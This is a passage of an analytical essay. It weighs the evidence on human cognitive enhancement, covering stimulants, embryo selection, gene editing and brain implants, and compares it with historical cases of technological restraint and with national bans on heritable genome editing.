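Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020) pooled 47 studies in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* The studies gave a stimulant or a placebo to healthy adults who were not short of sleep, then tested their memory, attention and self-control. In 14 studies with 572 participants, modafinil improved performance by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The only individual ability that clearly improved was updating, which means replacing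 old items in working memory with new ones. It improved by 0.28 standard deviations.

Methylphenidate did better, with an average effect of 0.21 across 24 studies. It moderately improved recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42), and had a smaller effect on holding back a wrong response (0.27). It had no measurable effect on switching between tasks. The ten studies of dexamphetamine also averaged 0.21, but their results varied so much that the true effect could be zero. Roberts and colleagues conclude that dexamphetamine produces no improvement, which is a bit stronger than their data allow. However, they excluded 22 papers because they lacked usable figures, and many of these reported no effect, so the averages for all three drugs may be too high.

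Laboratory tests of this kind last a few minutes and isolate one ability, whereas a job or a degree requires people to combine several. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, used a harder task called the knapsack problem. Participants see a set of items, each with a weight and a value, and must find the most valuable combination that stays under a weight limit. There are too many combinations to try them all, so searching systematically helps.

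Forty adults aged 18 to 35 took methylphenidate, dexamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo, one at each of four laboratory visits. Neither they nor the experimenters knew which one they had taken. At each visit they attempted eight puzzles twice, trying to pack a knapsack with the most valuable set of items that would fit. They found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that. But on the drugs, their knapsacks were worth slightly less on average, even though they worked harder. On methylphenidate they spent almost as long on the easiest puzzles as on the hardest ones after a placebo. They also moved more items in and out, and each move added less value. Their first full knapsack had less in common with the best one, which suggests that they had become less systematic.

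People who made better moves than average on the placebo tended to make worse moves than average on the drugs, and the other way round. Chance alone would weaken the link between a person's performance on two days but would not normally reverse it. But forty people is a small sample for a claim about individual differences. If the result holds up, the top students and programmers, who compete hardest, have the least to gain from these drugs.

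Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025), in *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, tested the drug on an exam, which is closer to what students want it for. They had 75 undergraduates study four short texts and sit an exam on them the next day. One group took 20 milligrams of methylphenidate before studying, another took it before the exam, and the third had only placebos. The average grades were 6.6, 7.0 and 6.4 out of 10, and the differences were not statistically significant. The trial is good evidence against a large benefit, but with about 25 students in each group it would usually miss an effect as small as the 0.21 that Roberts and colleagues found.

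Roberts and colleagues note that people perceive these drugs as effective enhancers, but *Enhancement stimulants* describes a trial of Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts, that found no effect on any of its many measures of memory, creativity and self-control. The perception matters for a collective action problem because people respond to the advantage they think their rivals have. A drug that does very little could still start an arms race among students who believe it works. Better information might end that race, though it could not if the drug really worked.

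Electrical stimulation has produced gains of about the same size. *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combined 23 trials in which healthy adults practised mental exercises while receiving either a weak current through the scalp or a sham current. The real current added 0.19 standard deviations. The benefit was clear on the tasks people had practised, but smaller and not statistically significant on other tests of working memory.

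### The best of ten embryos

Estimates of the gain from embryo selection are calculated statistically, because clinics can't wait twenty years to see how the embryos turn out before selling the service. The estimated gain depends on how many embryos a couple has and how well the genetic score predicts differences between them.

Let R² be the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts through direct genetic effects, meaning the effects of a person's own DNA. The predicted IQs of unrelated people then have a standard deviation of 15 × √R². Embryos from one couple differ less than strangers do, because all their DNA comes from the same two parents. Only about half of the genetic variance in a population lies within families, so the standard deviation among a couple's embryos is 15 × √(R²/2). The last ingredient is E(n), the average height of the best of n random draws from a normal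 distribution, in standard deviations above the mean. It is 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten. Choosing the top embryo instead of a random one therefore gives

Expected gain = 15 × E(n) × √(R²/2)

If R² is 0.10, the standard deviation among the embryos is 15 × √0.05, or about 3.35 points. The best of five embryos then has an expected advantage of 3.9 points, and the best of ten has 5.2. Extra embryos soon add little. With 100, far more than a normal round of IVF produces, the gain would be only 8.4 points. A more accurate score helps more, but R² has to quadruple for the gain to double.

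Estimates differ mainly because they use different values of R². In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom explored what might eventually be possible. They assumed a standard deviation among embryos of 7.5 points, which corresponds to an R² of 0.5, and calculated a gain of 11.5 points from selecting the best of ten. Ehud Karavani and colleagues, in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), used the scores available at the time and estimated a gain of about 2.5 points. The essay *Embryo selection* gives a ceiling of 9 points with ten embryos for scores based on common genetic variants, and estimates that the best score of 2016 would have given about 3.

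Predictors have improved considerably since then. The strongest recent one is a commercial product. When its makers compared siblings, its scores had a correlation of about 0.36 with results on a short reasoning test. Short tests are noisy, and parents presumably care about ability rather than a single test score, so the makers corrected for the noise and got a correlation of about 0.45. Squaring these correlations gives an R² of 0.13 or 0.20, which means a gain of 5.8 or 7.3 points with ten embryos. The company keeps its method secret, so outsiders cannot reproduce the score to check the figures.

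| R² | Where the figure comes from | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | roughly the best score of 2016 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.10 | the worked example | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| 0.20 | recent commercial score, corrected for test noise | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| 0.33 | ceiling for common variants in *Embryo selection* | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| 0.50 | Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 8.7 | 11.5 |

Comparing siblings is essential because, across a whole population, a score picks up more than the effects of a child's own genes. Parents with many variants linked to education also tend to own more books and live near better schools, so their children do well partly because of the home. Ancestry can also line up with regional differences in wealth. These patterns improve predictions about strangers but don't help a couple choose among their embryos, which would all grow up in the same home. According to The Infinitesimal's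 *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the benefit can be calculated from just the score's within-family accuracy and the genetic variation within the family. The commercial score's correlation fell by only about 12% within families, but other researchers have reported bigger drops.

The scores are also less accurate for people without European ancestry, because most of the people in the databases behind them have European ancestry. Most variants in a score are only markers that people tend to inherit together with a variant that affects the brain, and the pairing differs between populations. In an American sample, the commercial score kept about 66% of its effect in African Americans and 59% in East Asian Americans. If the same loss applies within families, an expected gain of 5.2 points shrinks to about 3.4 and 3.0 points respectively. To get the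 full benefit, a country such as China or Nigeria would first have to collect genetic and test data from a very large number of its citizens.

Even where the score works best, the result for one child is highly uncertain. If R² is 0.10 and siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5, another embryo picked at random from the same ten would have grown into a cleverer child than the one selected about one time in three. Karavani and colleagues found a similar pattern for height in large families, where the child with the highest score was usually not the tallest.

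Parents may not want to maximise predicted IQ. The interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, with Jonathan Anomaly of the embryo-screening company Herasight, reports that most do not just choose the embryo with the highest figure, and any weight they give to health reduces the gain in intelligence. The medical case for embryo selection may well be stronger. According to The Infinitesimal, choosing the embryo at lowest risk of a disease could cut the relative risk by close to half with some current scores. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* tried Herasight's longevity index on a set of twenty embryos and found that the healthiest could expect an extra 1.66 years of life. A couple who had their embryos tested for diabetes could use the same data to select for intelligence.

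### Editing many genes at once

People expect far more from gene editing than from selection. Editing is difficult, however, because intelligence depends on thousands of variants, each with a tiny effect.

In a simplified model, 10,000 variants contribute equally to half of the variation in IQ, and each comes in two equally common versions. Each favourable copy would then be worth about 0.15 IQ points, so an embryo would need about 100 successful edits to gain 15 points. The editors would also have to know which variants affect intelligence, because a genetic score can rely on markers that are merely inherited alongside those variants, and editing a marker does nothing. If only one in five of the chosen variants affected intelligence, the same gain would take 500 edits.

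The chance of an error grows with the number of edits. If each edit had a 99% chance of going in cleanly, all 100 would succeed in about 37% of embryos, and all 500 in fewer than 1%. An embryo also keeps dividing while the enzyme works, so some cells might receive an edit while their neighbours did not. Many variants affect several traits, so a long list of changes chosen for intelligence could raise the risk of an illness that nobody had checked for. Editing for intelligence therefore requires much better knowledge of what each variant causes, as well as better tools, and many countries have laws against it.

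Shulman and Bostrom discuss a way around the editing problem. Researchers would turn the cells of a selected embryo into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and select again, fitting several generations of breeding into the time of one pregnancy or a few. With ten embryos per round and five rounds, they estimate a gain of up to 65 IQ points. This is by far the largest estimate in this part of the literature, and a country that achieved it would have close to the overwhelming advantage Vinge had in mind. It is also the least tested. The additive model behind it comes from people within the normal range and may not hold four standard deviations above the average.

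### Implants beside keyboards and voices

Patients have gained most from implants. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes Casey Harrell's two years with his speech implant. His everyday speed was 56 words a minute, but his word accuracy of over 99% comes from tests in which he tried to speak aloud, at about 31 words a minute. He later found it less tiring to mouth the words silently. This was faster, at about 50 words a minute, but accuracy fell to 96.5%. He can also move a cursor by imagining movements, at 2.9 bits per second, a measure that combines speed and precision.

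Neuralink announced a higher speed in October 2026. IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, says a participant with ALS reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with 5.8% of words wrong, using the same 125,000-word vocabulary. The company has not said what kind of test this was. A month earlier, its competitor Paradromics announced that its first participant, a woman in Michigan with motor neuron disease, had used an implant to talk to her grandchildren on the phone in her own words.

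Progress has been quick. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* lists two earlier records, 62 words a minute with 23.8% of words wrong and 78 words a minute with 25% wrong. The top speed has hardly changed since then, but errors have fallen by about three quarters. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* compares the older results with what healthy people do without surgery, and the newer results can be compared in the same way.

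| | Words per minute | Words wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrell, trying to speak aloud | 31 | under 1% | Card and colleagues |
| Harrell, mouthing silently | 50 | 3.5% | Card and colleagues |
| Neuralink participant, first week | 75 | 5.8% | IT之家 |
| Healthy person typing on a phone | 36 | – | *Toward the Clinical Translation* |
| Advanced typist | 120 | – | Zheng and Meister |
| Healthy person in conversation | 160 | – | *Toward the Clinical Translation* |

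A patient with an implant can now write faster than most people type on a phone, but a healthy person can dictate text at twice the speed of the best implant, for free. All these devices decode attempted speech from the part of the brain that controls the mouth and tongue. They do not read thoughts that the user has not yet put into words, so the pace of speaking may limit them even when the decoding is perfect.

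### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour of almost any kind runs at about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to one well-chosen yes-or-no question. They argue against Elon Musk's case for selling brain implants to healthy people, which is that the brain could send far more information than fingers can type.

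Their first example is typing. An advanced typist produces two words a second, or about ten characters. Each character carries only about one bit of new information, because a reader who has seen the beginning of a sentence can usually guess the next letter, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. By the same method, speech at 160 words a minute carries about 13 bits per second, and the Neuralink participant's 75 words a minute carry about 6, or slightly less after accounting for errors.

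To test whether the fingers and tongue limit how fast people process information, Zheng and Meister look at tasks in which people take in information separately from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, the competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second, with the hands doing very little. Memory champions who learn the order of a shuffled pack of cards reach about 18 bits per second, and those who memorise strings of ones and zeros reach only about 5. The eye takes in about a billion bits per second, nearly all of which the brain discards.

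If people think at only about 10 bits per second, a faster connection to a computer would not carry more of their thoughts. Zheng and Meister call the belief that thinking is faster than this "the Musk illusion". People could have any one of a thousand thoughts in the next second, so they feel as if they were having all of them. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead.

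Estimates of how fast people process information vary. Zheng and Meister's survey includes estimates of 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, and a comparison of 17 languages that found 39 for speech, three times their own figure for spoken English. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist interviewed by The New York Times (2024), objected that they had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, which would raise the rate enormously. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Even if the true limit were 40 bits per second, an implant could make a fast typist about four times faster, whereas Musk, as quoted by Bublitz and colleagues, wants to increase bandwidth "by several orders of magnitude".

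*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to hardware. Additional electrodes can record more brain activity, but much of it is irrelevant to the task, just as how hard a typist hits the keys is irrelevant to the text. Performance depends on how fast a person can form and select the next action, and that speed may increase much more slowly than the number of electrodes.

A better objection is that an implant might be useful for something other than speed. Bublitz and colleagues point out that it opens a new channel, which could carry information the user is not aware of and send signals into the brain without passing through the senses. A device that strengthened memory or kept attention from drifting would make each bit more valuable without sending more bits. The estimate of 10 bits per second does not rule out such a benefit, but no trial has shown one in healthy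 people. The speech implants do not attempt it, since they only carry signals out of the brain.

### How strong the temptation has been

No tested method gives healthy adults a large mental advantage. Drugs and electrical brain stimulation improve performance by the equivalent of about two or three IQ points, averaged across laboratory tests, and may not help at all with difficult work. Embryo selection might add five to seven points, but the child would not enter the labour market for two decades. Present speech implants require brain surgery and would make a healthy person communicate more slowly. In the two-state game, the payoff for enhancing alone is therefore barely higher than the payoff for abstaining together, and for implants it is lower.

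A small rise in average IQ can still matter in a large population. When the average is 100, about 2.3% of people score above 130. If the average rose by 5.2 points and the spread stayed the same, about 4.9% would, so a country would have about twice as many people in the range from which it draws many of its scientists. To achieve this through embryo selection, it would have to persuade nearly every couple to have children by IVF. A government might be tempted to try, but its rivals would have years to notice.

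The rarity of enhancement among healthy people is therefore not proof that humanity can restrain itself, because hardly anyone has had much to give up. Students who take stimulants are equally poor evidence that restraint is impossible, since the benefit is partly imaginary and the pills cost only a few dollars each. Cognitive enhancement has not yet tested people's restraint with a large advantage, but other technologies have, and some of them offered their users a great deal of money or military power.

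## Historical cases of technologies that were held back

People usually abandon inventions because they cost too much or something else does the job better. To learn whether people can refuse a large advantage, a historian has to find cases where someone had a strong incentive to use a technology but abstained, and then ask why. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, collects such cases. It includes a case if an actor could have expected to gain a great deal but held back because of harms that would fall mainly on others, so a firm that drops a product to avoid bankruptcy does not qualify.

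Jeffrey Heninger investigated three cases for AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023): geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

### Three costly refusals

The best-known form of geoengineering would put fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect a little sunlight. Heninger estimates that this could stop or reverse global warming for $1–10 billion a year, with benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Even the lowest estimated benefit is 100 times the highest estimated cost. Side effects, such as weaker solar power and perhaps poorer harvests, might cost another $100 billion a year, which would lower that ratio to about nine to one.

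No government practices solar geoengineering, and AI Impacts traces this to opposition at the research stage. Climate scientists treated the subject as taboo until 2006, when the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo. The number of papers on it rose from one or two a year before then to more than 50 a year by 2009. Outdoor experiments proved harder to start, because most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, so funding agencies rarely pay for it, and environmental groups campaign against specific proposals. Researchers tried to arrange two stratospheric experiments between 2010 and 2023, and neither took place. Large countries seem unwilling to use a method that nobody has shown to be safe, and opponents cite the same lack of evidence as a reason not to run the experiments.

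A few people have gone ahead with geoengineering on a small scale. Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat* describes how the startup Make Sunsets launched balloons full of sulphur dioxide over Mexico in April 2022. Naked Capitalism's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) mentions a handful of small outdoor experiments, and quotes the climate scientist Katharine Ricke, who thinks it is reasonable for people to be anxious about "what they will lead to next and next and next". A few balloons make no difference to the climate. But governments have had little temptation to use geoengineering so far, because the worst damage from warming is still to come and the particles would work within months or years. Geoengineering is therefore better evidence that people can hold back research than that they can hold back use.

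Some countries rejected nuclear power while others used it heavily. France gets about 70% of its electricity from it. Italians voted against it in 1987, after the Chernobyl accident, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. Germany chose to give it up after the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima, Japan, and shut its last reactors in April 2023. The United States never banned it, but regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. After that, companies almost stopped building them.

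To estimate what Americans gave up by holding back nuclear power, AI Impacts supposes that nuclear plants replaced coal for a fifth of the country's electricity, about 800 terawatt-hours a year. If better rules made nuclear power $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal, Americans would save $16 billion a year. The switch would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year, because coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour and nuclear power causes 0.03.

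The estimate of money saved is less certain than the estimate of deaths, because it assumes that regulation is what made nuclear power expensive. The investment bank Lazard put the cost of new American nuclear power at $129–198 per megawatt-hour and that of large solar farms at $29–42. Solar farms produce nothing at night, but a power company that believes those figures has little reason to want a new reactor. The German evidence is firmer, because economists could study actual closures. Shutting half the country's reactors added $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, and air pollution killed about 1,100 more people a year. The benefit, from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, was worth $0.2 billion a year.

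These were national decisions, and other countries, including China and India, are still building reactors. The decisions also may not be permanent. Coda Story reports that Giorgia Meloni's government wants to revive Italy's nuclear industry, despite referendums against it in 1987 and 2011.

Heninger's third case is human challenge trials for covid vaccines. In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who falls ill. In a challenge trial, they deliberately infect far fewer volunteers and can have an answer in two months. Some 38,000 people in 166 countries volunteered for covid challenge trials, but researchers did not run one until regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts estimates that prompt challenge trials would have brought the vaccines forward by two months. If the pandemic cost the United States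 $10–22 trillion over 25 months, having vaccines two months earlier would have saved the country $0.8–1.8 trillion. The same method gives about 100,000 American lives saved, though comparing death rates before and after the vaccines arrived gives only 20,000.

Heninger's estimate that a challenge trial would have saved two months assumes that researchers could have finished their preparations by July 2020, when Pfizer and Moderna began their large trials. But he also reports that these preparations, which include growing the virus and finding a safe dose, take at least eight months. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, so preparations that began then would have ended in September at the earliest. A two-month trial would then have ended in November, when Pfizer published the results of its ordinary trial, and would have saved no time. Heninger also considers skipping the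 preparations and exposing volunteers directly to covid patients, which might have saved six months, but he calls this estimate very speculative.

### How people held them back

AI Impacts' summary, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, finds that the same few mechanisms recur in these cases. One is scientists' norms. A research field is small, its members depend on each other for funding and reputation, and politicians tend to defer to what they take to be its official view. These conditions let climate scientists hold back geoengineering without a law. They also made the restraint fragile, since one eminent chemist could end the taboo on publishing.

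Regulators also get blamed for harm but get little credit for benefits. Members of an ethics committee may become notorious if they approve a trial and a volunteer dies, but if they reject a trial that would have saved thousands of people, nobody will ever know who those people were. Pfizer or Moderna could probably have made billions of dollars in extra profit from a vaccine that arrived two months sooner, but the decision was not theirs alone. A country can resist a strong temptation by giving the decision to people who would not gain from yielding to it.

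Accidents can also turn the public against a technology, even when they do limited damage. The Japanese government has confirmed one death from radiation at Fukushima, although the evacuation killed many more people. The accident led Germany to abandon nuclear power. AI Impacts calls such events warning shots, but is unsure how much they create opposition and how much they give existing opponents a memorable example.

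Finally, restraint can reinforce itself. Until about 1970, the cost of building nuclear plants fell by a constant fraction each time the world's nuclear capacity doubled, because engineers learned from every plant. Once countries built fewer plants, engineers learned less and costs stopped falling, which was another reason not to build. The same may have happened with challenge trials, since more practice might have shortened those eight months. But under a ban on brain implants for healthy people, surgeons and engineers would keep learning by treating patients like Casey Harrell.

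AI Impacts considers the biggest reason to question all three cases to be that it is unclear who could have captured the value, so people may not have been strongly tempted. Geoengineering might be worth trillions to the world, but Heninger puts the net gain to a large country at only around $10 billion a year, and a coastal city could protect itself with levees for the same price or less. Nuclear power saves lives mostly by making the air cleaner, but a power company cannot charge the people who benefit. Enhancement would be a harder test of restraint, because someone who takes a drug that improves memory keeps much of the benefit.

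### Muddling along

Heninger uses nuclear power to argue that a technology can be held back for a long time without a world government or a police state. From 1978, the United States finished no newly begun reactor until 2023. The industry stagnated under regulation while the rest of the economy kept growing. Someone who had learned of this gap in advance might have guessed that a nuclear war or an economic collapse was coming. Heninger thinks restraint normally looks like this, and that a society which gives up a frightening technology will probably carry on much as before.

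He also argues that research does not simply move abroad when one country restricts it. Innovation in a field usually depends on one or a few cities with the right people, money and laws, and few other places can replace them. If so, Vinge's fear that somebody else will get there first is often exaggerated, and an agreement might last without Bostrom's singleton.

But the argument is weaker for technologies that already exist, such as Neuralink's implant. Heninger says that preventing a technology is much easier than stopping its spread once it exists. Most of his evidence covers pauses of about fifty years, and he admits that there is much less evidence for pauses of a thousand years.

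### A list of 160 candidates

Three cases are too few to show how often people refuse a technology. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases by his own count, though he says many of them need much more analysis. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he argues that people overlook such cases because arms races are easier to remember than weapons nobody built, which leave little trace. States pursued or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. For centuries the English did without mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

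One objection is that people dropped many of these technologies because they did not work well. Electric cars were as common as petrol cars in the United States around 1900, and poor batteries probably explain their decline better than Maas's suggestion that buyers found petrol engines more masculine. The energy batteries store per kilogram has risen about fivefold since 1990 alone, so an electric car in 1910 could store very little energy. Maas replies that hindsight also misleads people into assuming that whatever a government abandoned could never have worked. He accepts that some projects ended because they looked unworkable or too expensive, but attributes the end of others to infighting, treaties or real concern about the risks.

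One way to sort the list is by whether somebody else used the same technology successfully. Nuclear weapons meet this criterion, since nine states have them and many more could have built them. So does nuclear power, which Italy rejected while neighboring France used it. Teller's giant bomb does not, because nobody ever found a use for one. Even a carefully sorted list would not show how likely restraint is without a matching list of cases where people gave in to temptation.

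### Two treaties

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays until chemists found that they destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists them as a plausible case that the group has not investigated. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut CFC production, and they later agreed to phase it out. Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty, and the world has eliminated about 99% of the chemicals it controls.

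This is the closest thing on record to a worldwide abstention, and several things made it easier. A small number of chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and they could sell substitutes. People could keep their refrigerators, so they gave up little. Members restricted trade with non-members, and rich members helped poorer ones pay for the change. Atmospheric measurements could also reveal cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others then traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell.

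The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositary governments, secretly expanded its own weapons programme after signing, and the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the leak's military origin until 1992. The convention provided for no routine inspections, and a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons.

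The Soviet violation did not force every other country to follow. The United States had renounced germ weapons in 1969 and did not resume making them even when it suspected the Soviet Union of cheating, partly because it had nuclear weapons to fall back on. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, thinks a strong taboo still limits the spread of biological weapons, although he finds that none of the bans he surveyed was completely effective. History therefore gives no reason to expect a ban that is never violated.

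### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

The most striking case of restraint in McKibben's *Enough* is Japan's rejection of firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1867. The story comes from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, an American professor of English. Japanese armies were using guns with great success by 1575, but after 1637, according to Perrin, the country gave them up for more than 200 years. Kirkus Reviews called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". Maas's list also includes a 250-year firearms ban.

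Historians of Japan disagree with Perrin. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) summarises decades of Japanese research showing that guns remained common. One lord counted 1,630 guns among the villagers in part of his domain in 1634, and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors had 200. After a major uprising in 1637–38, the government appointed a new lord to one of the rebel areas, and he returned the surviving rebels' confiscated guns.

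The sword hunt of 1588 ordered villagers to hand over weapons, including firearms, but officials mostly enforced it against swords, because carrying a sword marked a man as a warrior. Villagers kept guns to hunt and to protect crops from boar and deer, and warriors kept theirs too. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) describes how a gun could be a farm tool or a ceremonial object, depending on who owned it.

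Gun production did decline, however. The shoguns licensed gunsmiths and controlled their sales, and workshops in the city of Sakai, which made 3,883 guns in 1653, were making a few hundred a year at most by about 1700. Designs barely changed. The blogger lupusyonderboy, in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 1)*, objects that even if Perrin is wrong about why Japan abandoned firearms, he could still be right that it did. The village records rule out abandonment, but they are compatible with a long halt in military development, which is the part of McKibben's example that still holds.

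Japan's limits on firearms under the Tokugawa shogunate depended on unusual conditions. The government was strong enough to stop the country's lords from fighting each other, it restricted foreign trade, and no foreign power attacked. The arrangement failed once outsiders with better weapons arrived.

It ended, according to the historian Toru Hoya, after Britain defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–42. Japanese gunners began to adopt Western methods, and from the 1850s the shogun's government planned to make Western-style guns by the thousand. By then Western guns were much better than Japanese ones. In one Western test at 400 yards, older muskets hit a large target with 4.5% of their shots and the new rifles with 52.5%. At a contest in 1865, the lord of Satsuma watched masters of the traditional matchlock repeatedly miss a metal target at 200 yards, and the few bullets that hit it barely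 marked it. An eleven-year-old boy then fired an American rifle, and his bullets went halfway through the metal.

Japan's two centuries of restraint on guns ended within a generation. Satsuma bought about 6,600 foreign guns in 1867 and 1868 and helped to overthrow the shogunate. In 1873 the new government introduced conscription, and the warrior class lost its military role.

The supposed Chinese bans on seafaring and the Ottoman ban on printing, two other popular examples, are no stronger. Sandberg considers their content, length and effect highly debatable.

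### Enhancement compared with the other cases

Sandberg concludes from his own survey that bans can work when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce. Bans tend to fail when the technology is cheap, easy to hide and attractive to many. The table compares the cases on five related features. A plus means the feature makes restraint easier, and a minus means it makes restraint harder. The marks are rough judgements, and adding them up would wrongly treat the features as equally important.

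| | Who captures the gain | Visibility | Capable actors | Does one defector matter? | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | mostly the world at large (+) | high at full scale (+) | many states (−) | yes, for everyone's climate (−) | low so far (+) |
| Nuclear power | mostly the public (+) | high (+) | dozens of states (−) | very little (+) | billions of dollars a year (−) |
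| Covid challenge trials | mostly the public (+) | high (+) | a few specialised centres (+) | yes, one trial informs everyone (−) | possibly very high (−) |
| CFCs | makers and users (−) | high, through air samples (+) | few large makers (+) | only a big one (+) | low, given substitutes (+) |
| Biological weapons | the state that has them (−) | low (−) | many states (−) | yes, in a war (−) | low for nuclear powers (+) |
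| Better guns in Tokugawa Japan | the lord who has them (−) | fairly high (+) | a few gunsmithing towns (+) | yes (−) | low until the 1850s (+) |
| Stimulant drugs | the user (−) | low (−) | almost any country (−) | very little (+) | low (+) |
| Embryo selection | parents and child (−) | low (−) | any country with IVF clinics (−) | not for decades (+) | low (+) |
| Implants for healthy people | users and makers (−) | fairly high (+) | few companies (+) | very little at present (+) | low (+) |

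Like CFCs, brain implants have features that make them easier to restrict. Few companies can make them, brain surgery is hard to hide, and healthy people already have a good substitute in the phone. Drugs and embryo selection would be much harder to police, because pharmacies and IVF clinics can provide enhancement without any outward sign of it.

The last two columns could change quickly, though. Enhancement gets a plus in both only because the gains researchers have measured so far are small. If an implant gave its users a large and lasting advantage, a single defector would matter, and those who waited would give up a lot. The implant's makers might still be few and easy to find, but a government would have a reason to protect them, as the Soviet Union protected its germ factories.

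## How the bans on gene-edited children have held

Heritable genome editing is missing from that table because many governments have already banned it. The bans apply whether the aim is to prevent a disease or to raise intelligence, so they are the closest existing test of whether the world can refrain from altering people.

Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, searched for laws, regulations, guidelines and treaties on the subject in 106 countries and found them in 96. In 75 countries the rules prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though five of these (Belgium, Colombia, Italy, Panama and the United Arab Emirates) allow for exceptions. No country expressly permits starting such a pregnancy.

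The share of countries with a ban depends on which countries are counted. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, written by one of the survey's authors, reports that only 78 of the surveyed countries have a policy specifically on heritable editing. The practice is prohibited in 96% of those 78 countries and 71% of all the countries surveyed, but less than 40% of the world's countries are known to prohibit it. Many of the others probably have no laboratory capable of it, though a foreign company could set one up.

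The center campaigns against heritable editing, but the legal texts behind the count are published, so anyone can check it. The count covers only the wording of the rules. *Response to Levrier re* (Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn, 2021), a reply to a critic, explains that the count was not an attempt to work out how courts might apply the rules or why legislatures might revise them.

Some rules have changed since 2020. China made implanting an edited embryo a crime in 2021. South Africa seemed to move the other way in 2024, when its research ethics guidelines set out conditions for research on heritable editing, which some critics read as permission. The question is still open there, and in November 2026 the Center for Genetics and Society published news of a national dialogue at the University of Pretoria on whether the country should ever allow the practice.

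Only 23 of the countries surveyed prohibit laboratory research that edits embryos nobody will implant, while 11 explicitly permit it and most have no policy. Opponents of geoengineering stopped even the experiments, but the bans on gene-edited children mostly begin at pregnancy, so scientists can keep improving the technique.

### How the bans work

The Oviedo Convention of 1997 is a binding treaty that 29 European countries have joined. It allows changes to the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not to alter the genome of any descendants. This rule does not depend on risk, so a member could not allow heritable editing even if it became perfectly safe. But each member must enforce the rule itself, and any member can leave by giving notice. Britain and Germany never joined, although both have national bans.

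The United States Congress stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering embryo editing, though no federal law makes it a crime. A company that wants to test a new biological product on people must apply to the FDA, and may normally begin 30 days after the agency receives the application unless the agency objects. For about a decade, Congress has attached a rider of roughly 100 words to the yearly spending bill that bars the FDA from acknowledging any application involving embryos with a heritable modification. The law treats such an application as if it had never arrived, so the 30 days never start.

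The rider lapses unless Congress renews it each year. A House subcommittee left it out in 2019, and the full committee put it back. NPR (2025) reported in August that some observers thought the prohibition could change under the Trump administration, which favours deregulation and supports IVF. Without the rider, the FDA could review an application but would not have to approve it.

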